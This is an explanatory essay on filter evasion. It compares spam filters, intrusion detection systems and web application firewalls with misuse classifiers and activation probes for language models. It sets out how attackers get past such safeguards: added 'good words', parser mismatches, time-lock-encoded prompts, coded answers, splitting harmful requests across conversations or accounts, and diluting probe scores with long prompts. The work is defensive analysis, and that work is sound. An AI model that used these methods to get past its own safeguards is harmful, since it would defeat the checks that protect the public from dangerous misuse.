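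$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Each word now adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The original three words add up to 6.2, the threshold of 0.9 corresponds to 2.2, and each word at 0.01 subtracts 4.6. Under the standard CRS points, harmless text can't lower a request's score. But some of the weights that Scano and colleagues trained for ModSecurity were negative, so an attacker might be able to lower the score by adding whatever triggers those rules.

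Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They tested two filters. One was a naive Bayes filter, which works out each word's weight separately, much as Graham's does. The other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression that adjusts all the weights together. Lowd and Meek trained both on 500,000 messages that volunteers using Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

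They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail. No mail provider would accept that rate, although part of it came from volunteers mislabelling messages. They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely | None |
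| Common English words, best list | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in English but rare in spam, best list | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 to 4,300 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 to 69,000 |

Adding random words to spam backfired because so many spammers already did it that the words had become a sign of spam. The shortest lists of words that got spam through came from sending test messages to the filter and observing which ones it blocked. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

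On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it half the time because its training had given a few words very large weights. An AI developer who compares classifiers only on ordinary prompts could also pick the one that is easier to bypass. The word counts probably won't carry over to modern classifiers, which use context instead of just adding up fixed weights for each word. But attackers can learn from any classifier's decisions, and a chatbot's users usually see at once when it refuses them.

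### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can work the words into plausible sentences. The filter could give inconsistent verdicts to confuse anyone testing it, but a spammer can repeat each test and take the average, and the deliberate errors also affect honest senders. Retraining the filter often was the only remedy they found effective.

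In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam under attack, depending on how the spammer had found the words. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with 5,000 recent messages, including spam they had disguised, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters recovered almost completely.

This test was fairly easy because the second round of spam used the same word lists the filters had just learned. A real spammer would look for new ones. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the result depends on who adapts faster, and they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter. Retraining also gives spammers a way to damage the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which tampering made a filter more likely to mistake legitimate mail for spam. Users who lose enough real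 messages may stop trusting the filter.

An AI developer can retrain a separate misuse classifier, much as a mail provider retrains a spam filter. This is easier than retraining the language model, which the developer would have to test again on ordinary questions. Whichever it retrains, the developer lacks the free training examples that mail providers get from the millions of people who report spam because they dislike receiving it. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot wanted them and won't report them, so the developer has to find the classifier's misses by other means, such as paid testers or reviews of past conversations.

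### Anticipating the spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build a filter that accounts in advance for the spammer's next move. They describe filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains from each delivered spam, but every change to the message takes effort and can weaken the sales pitch. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes.

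The spammer moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. Let *x* be the original message, *x′* an altered version, *W*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of the changes and *L* the filter's score in logarithmic form. If the score of *x* exceeds the threshold by gap(*x*), the spammer looks for the cheapest alteration that closes the gap:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x)-L(x')\geq \text{gap}(x).$$

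The spammer sends the message unchanged if every disguise would subtract more than a delivery is worth. In the main experiments, a delivery was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the disguise stopped being worthwhile.

The new filter then allows for this strategy. Write *A*(*x*) for the spammer's best alteration of *x*. When *x′* arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spams that the spammer would have turned into it:

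$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

A message that looks innocent therefore becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for a lot of common spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The figures below are for the setting in which blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as letting a spam through.

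| Spammer's strategy | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the new filter caught as much spam as the ordinary one had before. Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages. The new filter did worse against spam that used synonyms, missing about a third of it.

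These results depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the exact weight of every word but doesn't realise that the filter has changed. The filter's formula also assumes that the spammer finds the best disguise every time. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this last assumption helps the filter clear some legitimate messages that merely look like spam. The serious drawback is that if disguising a blatant spam would have been worthwhile for the spammer, the filter assigns zero probability to the undisguised version and lets it through. A mail provider would therefore need to keep the ordinary filter running as well, to catch spammers who don't bother with a disguise.

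When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers use a good word heavily, the filter stops treating it as evidence that a message is legitimate. Spammers then drop the word, it becomes a good word again, and they return to it. A defender who retrains only on recent examples may therefore have to relearn how to detect old tricks.

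*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, calls this work pioneering and notes that fraudsters adapt similarly, for example by making many small transactions when large ones attract attention. Lowd and Meek were more critical of the assumption that attackers know everything about the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, they studied how much an attacker can learn just by sending queries. An attacker in that position is closer to someone using a commercial chatbot.

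The cost model is probably the most useful part of the game for AI developers. A spammer earns very little from each message, so even a small extra cost can make a disguise unprofitable. But a person planning a serious crime may value a single answer enough to spend weeks trying to get it. Making misuse take more work should therefore deter casual users much more than determined ones.

### From the message to the sender

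Spammers can keep rewriting their messages, so mail providers also judge who is sending them. A provider keeps a reputation for each internet address and each domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, users' spam reports can lower a domain's reputation over time, which makes its future messages more likely to go to the spam folder.

Reputation is of little use if spammers can pretend to be somebody else, and email has traditionally allowed senders to put any address they like in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder:

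- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** connects these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain in the "From" line. The owner can also publish a preference for what should happen to messages that fail.

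The IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* explains that the receiving organisation still makes the final decision. The IETF, which develops internet standards, put the updated protocol on its standards track in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

For years, senders could choose not to authenticate their mail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that Google would require large senders to do so from February 2024, and that Yahoo supported the change. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. These senders may still choose a DMARC policy of "none", which requests no action against messages that fail the DMARC check.

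Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, that is 5 and 15 complaints. A domain that reaches 5,000 messages a day even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, and splitting the mail between subdomains doesn't prevent this. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets authentication rules similar to Google's for Outlook.com from May 2025. The company planned to send offending messages to the junk folder at first and reject them later.

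Authenticated mail can still be spam, because a spammer can register a new domain and set up all three standards correctly. But complaints will count against that domain, and a replacement starts with no history. Google advises new senders to start with low volumes and increase them slowly, and it limits how many messages each domain and IP address can deliver in a given time. A spammer who has to abandon a domain therefore loses whatever sending capacity that domain had built up.

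Google's evidence for the rules mostly concerns compliance. Kumaran wrote that an earlier requirement had cut the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the newer rules, a 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in promoting these numbers. The figures also don't measure how much spam disappeared, since some spammers may have started to authenticate their mail.

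Spammers can also exploit another sender's good reputation. iTnews' *Spam filters less effective, report says* describes an earlier round of tests in which many products missed twice as much spam as they had a few months before. Martijn Grooten, who ran the tests for Virus Bulletin, suspected that spammers were evading blocklists of addresses and domains by sending from legitimate systems they had broken into.

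### How much spam gets through

Google claims to block more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Kumaran put the number of unwanted emails blocked at nearly 15 billion a day in 2023, and Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives a similar rate of nearly 10 million a minute. If 15 billion is 99.9% of the total, about 15 million unwanted messages still reach Gmail inboxes every day.

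Google hasn't explained on these pages how it counts the messages it misses. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on spam helps Gmail block 20% more of it, but a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail. The 20% figure may reflect a larger volume of spam, or messages that Google hadn't previously counted as spam.

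Independent tests also find very high detection rates, at least for the best products. In June 2026, Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) recorded a catch rate of 99.982% for Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, with no false positives. But performance can change quickly. Coro Email Security caught 99.758% of spam in Virus Bulletin's December 2025 test but 92.759% in the March 2026 test, so the share it missed was about 30 times as large. At least one of the test's sources, Project Honey Pot, collects spam with decoy addresses, so the results probably reflect how well products catch mass mailings more than how well they catch fraud aimed at one person.

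Graham hoped that good filters would end spam. He estimated that at most 15 recipients in a million responded, and expected spammers to give up once filters pushed the rate low enough. Filters have become about as good as he wanted, yet Kaspersky still counts nearly half of all email as spam. Sending is apparently so cheap that spammers still profit from the few messages that get through or reach people with weaker filters.

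### Accounts, bans and verified users

AI developers can judge the sender as well as the message. A developer that requires accounts can count each user's flagged prompts, slow down users who have many and ban those who persist. It can also apply stricter safeguards to new accounts and relax them as users build a record, much as Gmail lets senders increase their volume gradually. These measures can be added to a classifier or safety training without changing either.

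Suppose a classifier stops 99.9% of harmful prompts and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. A user with unlimited attempts would need about 693 for an even chance of success. If the developer bans an account after ten flagged prompts, each account gives the user only about a 1% chance, so the user would need about 70 accounts. Getting that many is fairly easy if an account requires only an email address, but hard if it requires proof of identity. The real protection would be weaker, because people learn from refusals and improve their later attempts. A strict limit would also ban some legitimate users, such as a virologist whose work keeps triggering the classifier.

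A developer can help such users by verifying them and giving them different safeguards. OpenAI took this approach to computer security in September (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to expand access through a programme called Daybreak and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards there. In the same month, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Separating access in this way lets a developer keep a strict threshold for the general public without refusing every professional.

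DMARC can confirm which domain sent a message but not whether the sender is honest, and checking an AI user's employer has the same limitation. A verified user can also have dishonest colleagues or lose control of an account, just as spammers have taken over legitimate mail servers. Developers therefore have reason to keep monitoring verified accounts, especially those that can get more dangerous answers.

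Spammers also have to send many messages, which helps email defences. At Graham's response rate, a spammer needs about 67,000 delivered messages for one reply, so a filter that blocks 99.9% of spam raises the number they have to send to about 67 million. Traffic on that scale attracts complaints and runs into rate limits. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, and their account may look ordinary until they get it.

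Google can wait for complaints because a single spam email rarely does much harm. An AI developer can do the same with misuse that also depends on volume, such as writing thousands of fraudulent emails. When one answer could be catastrophic, the developer has to rely on verification, a strict classifier and the model's own safety training. A spammer has to get past Google's servers to reach Gmail users, but a user banned by one AI developer can try another company or run an openly available model at home, where there is no account to close.

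## When the filter and the system behind it read an input differently

An attacker on a network can sometimes get past a filter without changing the attack, by exploiting a difference between how the filter and the target process the same data. This kind of bypass recurs in every generation of perimeter filter, from the packet monitors of the 1990s to the classifiers around language models. It differs from adding good words to spam, where the spammer has to change the message until the filter's score falls.

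### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, found this weakness in the intrusion detection systems of their time. These systems passively copied packets as they passed and tried to reconstruct the connection between two other machines. But a packet does harm only through what the receiving machine does with it, so the detection system has to predict that machine's behaviour, often without enough information. For example, the receiving machine may have run out of memory and dropped the packet, its operating system may reject a damaged packet that another would accept, or the packet may never arrive.

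An attacker can exploit an intrusion detection system (IDS) that wrongly predicts which packets the receiving machine will accept. An insertion attack uses packets that the IDS accepts but the machine rejects, while an evasion attack uses packets that the machine accepts but the IDS rejects.

Ptacek and Newsham illustrate both insertion and evasion with phf, a web server program that attackers were known to target. An IDS could look for attacks on it by searching web requests for the string "phf". In the insertion version, the attacker sends the three letters in separate packets and places between them packets of extra letters that the IDS accepts but the server discards. The IDS assembles a string in which p, h and f are no longer adjacent, while the server assembles the original request and runs the program. In the evasion version, the attacker puts some of the letters in packets that only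 the server accepts, so the IDS assembles an incomplete string that matches no signature.

One way an attacker can send a packet that reaches the IDS but not the server is to set the counter that every packet carries. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero. If the IDS is nearer to the attacker than the server is, the attacker can set the counter high enough for the packet to pass the IDS but too low for it to reach the server.

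The Internet Protocol lets a machine split a packet into fragments, and two fragments can overlap and contain different data. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux and 4.4BSD sometimes replaced it with the newer data. An intrusion detection system that watches both kinds of machine can't use one rule to reassemble fragments for all of them.

A stricter IDS discards more doubtful packets, which prevents insertion but makes evasion easier, and a more lenient one has the opposite problem. Some mismatches are bugs that a programmer can fix, such as an IDS never verifying a packet's checksum. Others are ambiguities, where nobody can tell from the packet alone what will happen to it. Ptacek and Newsham list nine of these. Six depend on the receiving machine's operating system, two on the network's layout and one on the machine's configuration.

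Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial intrusion detection systems (IDSs). All four were vulnerable to insertion, evasion and denial of service, in which the attacker crashes or overloads the IDS. A passive IDS always fails open, so traffic continues when it goes down. Ptacek and Newsham acknowledge that real attackers can rarely inject whatever characters they like. The products they tested are long gone, but predicting how another machine will behave is still difficult.

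A filter in the path of the traffic avoids some of these problems. A proxy, for instance, reassembles the packets itself and opens its own connection to the server, so tricks with fragments and counters achieve little. It still has to interpret the message inside the packets, and most later WAF bypasses exploit that step.

### Rewriting the traffic

A WAF such as ModSecurity normalises its own copy of a request before comparing it with its rules, but the application still receives the original. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed changing the traffic itself. A normaliser sits in the path into a site and removes ambiguities from packets before they reach the intrusion detection system (IDS) or the receiving machine. If fragments overlap, for example, the normaliser can assemble them and send on one complete packet. It doesn't matter which version of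 the data it keeps, as long as the IDS and the receiving machine get the same one.

*Network Intrusion Detection* describes three drawbacks of normalisation. The more a normaliser does, the more it has to remember about each connection, the more it slows traffic, and the more it interferes with what the two ends meant to send. An attacker can target the normaliser's memory by sending large numbers of fragments that never form a complete packet. Normalisation can also interfere with honest traffic. For example, a normaliser could raise every packet's counter so that none expires between the IDS and the server, but network engineers deliberately send packets with low counters to trace a route, and their tools would stop working properly.

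Speed was less of an obstacle. Handley and colleagues wrote a normaliser called norm that processed 100,000 packets a second in memory. They thought a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction.

A 2007 post on the IDS mailing list describes three options. The operator can profile the machines on the network so that the IDS applies the right rules for each one. The IDS can also "bifurcate", or follow every possible interpretation at once, but the post describes this approach as fundamentally limited, probably because the interpretations multiply. If each ambiguous packet has two readings, *n* of them produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. Finally, the receiving machine can report to the IDS in real time how it has interpreted the traffic. Developers who read a language model's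 internal state do something similar, though the post predates such models.

### How attackers bypass WAFs

Bod (2026), a penetration tester at the security company Quarkslab, describes several ways in which a WAF and the application behind it can disagree. The simplest uses encoding, which lets web software represent one character in several ways. An attacker can encode a character twice. If the WAF decodes the text once and the application decodes it again, the WAF compares its signatures with text that is still partly encoded. Unusual space characters have a similar effect when the WAF doesn't normalise them.

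An attacker can also split an attack across fields. When a request contains two fields with the same name, PHP keeps the last, Flask and Django keep the first, and ASP.NET joins them. A WAF that checks each field separately may find two harmless pieces, while an ASP.NET application receives the whole attack. This is much the same problem as overlapping fragments, with web frameworks in place of operating systems.

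Another class of attack exploits the fact that many WAFs, to save time, examine only the first part of a large request. Bod's list of limits runs from 8 kilobytes for Google Cloud Armor's default to as much as 1 gigabyte for Radware's cloud service. An attack beyond the limit reaches the application unchecked, unless the application refuses requests that large. Operators often have to raise the limit or make an exception for pages where users upload files.

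The last class involves message boundaries. In request smuggling, two machines place the end of a web request at different points, so an attacker can hide a second request inside the first. The same mismatch can occur within a request, when the WAF and the application place the start of a form field at different points.

Bod doesn't recommend that attackers start with disguises, because finding one that works takes many suspicious requests, which defenders easily notice. It is often simpler to avoid the WAF, for instance by finding the web server's own address and contacting it directly. Improving how the WAF interprets requests would not prevent that.

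### 1,207 bypasses without changing the attack

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for these disagreements with a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of slightly different inputs. Each request it generated contained a simple, undisguised attack that the WAFs' standard rules would normally block. The fuzzer altered the headers and the structure around the attack but never the attack itself. The researchers sent the requests through five WAFs to small test applications built with popular web frameworks.

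A request counted as a bypass only if the WAF let it through and the framework extracted the attack intact. The second condition matters because WAFs pass many malformed requests that no application can use. Without it, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses.

The tests covered multipart, a format common for file uploads, and JSON and XML, which are for structured data. A multipart request separates its fields with a marker, which the sender specifies in a header. In one bypass, the header specified the marker in two different ways. The WAF used one and the framework used the other, so the WAF never examined the field that contained the attack.

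Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 unique bypasses from 373,670 requests and sorted them into 24 classes. Of these bypasses, 351 were in multipart, 299 in XML and 557 in JSON. Dividing bypasses by requests doesn't give a success rate, because the team removed duplicates and alterations that made no difference, then counted the remaining bypasses separately for each pairing of WAF and framework.

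The abstract says that the bypasses affected five WAFs, including Amazon's. But the results table marks Amazon's as not bypassed, and the paper later cites this as evidence that good parsing works. The correct number therefore appears to be four: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity.

All five WAFs ran with their default settings, and the details date from July 2024. Akhavani and colleagues argue that the choice of rules made little difference, since a rule can't match an attack that the WAF has failed to find. Microsoft's response complicates this argument, because the company said a newer rule set already dealt with the bypasses. Google paid a reward for the report, and Cloudflare said it was working on a fix.

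To find out whether the bypasses would matter on real sites, the researchers looked at the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites. Most of the forms used a simpler format than the three in the study, but an attacker can choose a different one. More than 90% of the sites tested responded the same way when the researchers re-sent the form as multipart. That figure covers a few dozen sites at most, because about half of the 100 had dropped out for reasons such as language. The researchers sent no attacks, so they established only that these sites accept the format.

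One proposed remedy, HTTP-Normalizer, reads each multipart request with a strict parser built from the official grammar. It rejects any request that breaks the grammar or relies on outdated features, and rewrites the rest in standard form, keeping only the necessary parts. Of 63 sample bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight. Cloudflare's WAF then blocked all eight.

Akhavani and colleagues tested the tool only on multipart bypasses, because it doesn't handle XML or JSON, which account for 71% of the bypasses in the study. The abstract's claim that the tool normalises or blocks every bypass is therefore too broad. They also checked for false positives only with valid examples from three software projects. Real browsers and apps can send less tidy requests, so a site that rejects every irregular request may lose some customers. Amazon's result is better evidence that a commercial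 WAF can avoid such mismatches, at least in the two formats they tested it with.

### The same principle for language models

A filter assesses its own interpretation of an input, which may differ from what the protected system does with that input. Even if it assesses harm perfectly, it will sometimes be wrong unless its interpretation and the system's behaviour are equally harmful for every input an attacker can send. A normaliser avoids this problem by replacing or rejecting inputs that the filter and the system might interpret differently.

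A firewall can reject malformed web requests because a published standard defines a correct one. English has no such standard, and a filter that rejected every prompt with two possible readings would reject much ordinary conversation. Developers can still normalise some text. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes automated tests that converted encoded answers into plain English before a language model graded them. But a normaliser that paraphrased every prompt would have to be a language model itself, and it might change what an honest user had asked for.

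Misuse classifiers that run inside a WAF can also be bypassed when the WAF and the application parse a request differently. Cloudflare's filter has to find the prompt within a web request before Llama Guard can classify it, and applications commonly send prompts as JSON, the format in which Akhavani and colleagues found the most bypasses. If the WAF extracts different text from what the model receives, even an accurate classifier can miss a harmful prompt. This risk is an inference, since the study didn't include AI filters.

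### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers usually want a misuse classifier to use much less compute than the model it protects. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. One standard puzzle asks for

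$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

where *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Without the primes, the solver is assumed to have no faster method than squaring *r* and taking the remainder *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut:

$$e=2^t\bmod (p-1)(q-1),\qquad f(n,r)=r^e\bmod n.$$

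If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, squaring *r* ten times and taking the remainder after division by 77 each time gives 16. The shortcut gives *e* = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is also 16 but takes only two squarings. With very large primes and a much larger *t*, the puzzle is still quick to make but slow to solve.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then generates a prompt word by word, using these digits wherever a text generator would normally make a random choice, so the prompt looks just like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for *t* steps can't detect anything unusual.

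The argument depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Innocent prompts must vary enough to hide the digits. The filter's developer may query the model but can't inspect its weights. Most importantly, somebody must have built the model to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

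The paper also covers filters that can edit a prompt as well as reject it, which is the closest it comes to normalisation. The proof for these filters uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text that survive editing. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives it too, again with a specially built model.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that an external filter using little compute will work for every possible model. They don't show that any commercial model has prompts like these, or how much misuse an imperfect filter would stop. Ball and colleagues go further than their proofs when they conclude that external filters can't achieve safety. In practice, though, a developer who makes a classifier use less compute may also widen the range of prompts that only the model can interpret.

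A separate theorem covers output filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer and may have more computing power than the model. For any ordinary model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose harmful answers look the same as the first model's safe ones to any efficient filter. They define harm so that detecting it requires solving a puzzle that takes extremely long. That definition might fit a business plan whose damage appears years later, but it fits ordinary misuse poorly. Someone who wants dangerous instructions has to be able to understand them, so recognising the harm can't take that long unless the user has a key that the filter lacks.

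### Judging meaning, and harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the case in which the user does have such a key. If two friends agree that "the roses are out" means "meet at noon", nobody can work out what the message means without knowing about the agreement, however clever they are.

The formal version assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation *g* that the user requests, and that the user may know how to reverse it. For any harmful text *y* and harmless text *z* of permitted length, some transformation gives *g*(*y*) = *z*. Any harmless-looking answer could therefore encode a harmful one. A filter that checks only the answer and must never let harmful meaning through has to block either everything or nothing.

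Real filters can work with much less than certainty, and most answers aren't coded messages. The user also has to explain the code to the model, usually in the prompt, where another filter may detect it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this impossibility result does not apply to a filter that considers the prompt and the answer together.

The assumption about the model's abilities matters too, because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using Claude Opus 4 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two methods of evading classifiers. The gap between the two methods worried them because attackers might find others that reduce accuracy even less. Newer models may also follow complicated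 instructions with fewer mistakes.

When the text is a program, even full knowledge of the prompt isn't enough for certainty. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable, though the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues compare the practical difficulty with malware detection, where defenders also have to judge programs written to deceive them.

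Their other argument is that a user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations, without disguising any of them, and combine them into something harmful. Every answer may be permissible, and the filter may interpret every one correctly, but the harm arises later, outside the system. In the most extreme version, the filter allows only two possible answers, and the user still extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A text of 2,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 questions, so limiting the questions from each account would make this very slow.

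In the ordinary version, the user must know which parts to request and how to assemble them. Someone who knows this may need less help from the model. Developers therefore worry most about this argument where the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble.

### Judging the whole exchange

A filter that examines a model's answers does not have to predict how the model will respond to a prompt. The first version of *Constitutional Classifiers*, from the AI company Anthropic, therefore had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

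Judging inputs and outputs separately can leave each classifier without information that the system as a whole has. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found two kinds of bypass that exploit this. In one, the input classifier missed a harmful request that the model could piece together. In the other, the output classifier couldn't see the prompt, and the answer seemed harmless without it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It first checks the prompt alone, then judges each new batch of the model's text together with everything that came before. The classifier needed no special training. The team gave their existing input classifier the answer as well as the prompt. In tests by people paid to attack the system, serious bypasses per attempt fell by about half. But the system cost about 50% more to run, because a larger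 classifier now had to check the answers.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, which removes the mismatch that arises when an answer makes sense only alongside its prompt. But it still interprets the text separately from the model. If the model can follow instructions that defeat the smaller classifier, an attacker can exploit the difference. Ball and colleagues' theorem covers this situation.

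### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. These numbers represent the text as the model has interpreted it. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

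$$P(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w\cdot a+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant.

The probe uses the model's own interpretation of the text. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may contain some trace of the meaning, even when the words would mislead an external classifier. Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, since it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals. A probe also takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

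The probe nearly matched the larger external classifier on a collection of past attacks. More usefully, the two made different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier caught more attacks than either alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so access to the model's own interpretation doesn't remove false positives.

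A developer still has to turn thousands of separate token scores into one decision, and this can reintroduce an old weakness. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts performed badly on long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over 10,000 tokens, of which ten are harmful and score +10 while the rest score −1. The average is

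$$\frac{10\times 10-9{,}990\times 1}{10{,}000}\approx -0.99,$$

so the prompt looks harmless. An attacker can achieve something similar with a WAF by adding enough text to exceed its inspection limit, although the WAF ignores the attack completely and the probe only dilutes it. Kramár and colleagues don't make this comparison.

Their solution was to use the highest score instead of the average. In the example, the highest score is +10, however much harmless text surrounds it. But a single stray score could then block an innocent prompt, so they also tried averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues similarly smoothed their scores over 16 tokens during training.

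Google has used work by Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes that detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. The study covered only prompts, so these probes examine how the model interprets a request but not its answer. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A probe recognises patterns that resemble its training data, so an attacker may find a request that the model can interpret but the probe misses. Training on long prompts or more varied attacks would reduce the number of such requests, but long prompts would have made training more than ten times as expensive.

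The table shows how each design changes the mismatch. The pairings are inferences from these studies, and each row describes a filter that uses only the information listed.

| What the filter judges | Mismatch it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Disguises that the filter can decode for itself | Anything that only the model can work out |
| The answer | The need to predict what the model will do | Answers that depend on the prompt for their meaning |
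| The whole exchange | Answers that look harmless without the prompt | Text that the model understands better than the classifier does |
| The model's activations | The need to interpret the text separately | Patterns that the probe hasn't learned, and errors in combining its scores |
| Several conversations from one account | Harmless parts that one user collects over time | Parts collected through several accounts or different companies' models |

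The last row requires a record that spans conversations. Even a probe that interprets every prompt exactly as the model does can't detect a plan that the user has never typed into any one conversation. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security, so that a developer can decide who may ask for certain things and notice when someone assembles a suspicious collection. This would require the developer to keep and compare users' conversations, including those of the many people whose questions are related for innocent reasons.

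## Blocking the known bad or allowing only the known good

Most of the filters described so far use a blocklist, which lets everything through except what it lists as bad. An allowlist stops everything except what it lists as good. The choice matters most for inputs that nobody anticipated, which only a blocklist lets through.

### The case for default denial

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure computer systems. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless somebody has specifically granted it. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* reprints their argument, which is mainly about mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out somebody who should have access and who then complains, whereas one in a list of prohibitions usually lets in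 somebody who shouldn't, and nobody may notice.

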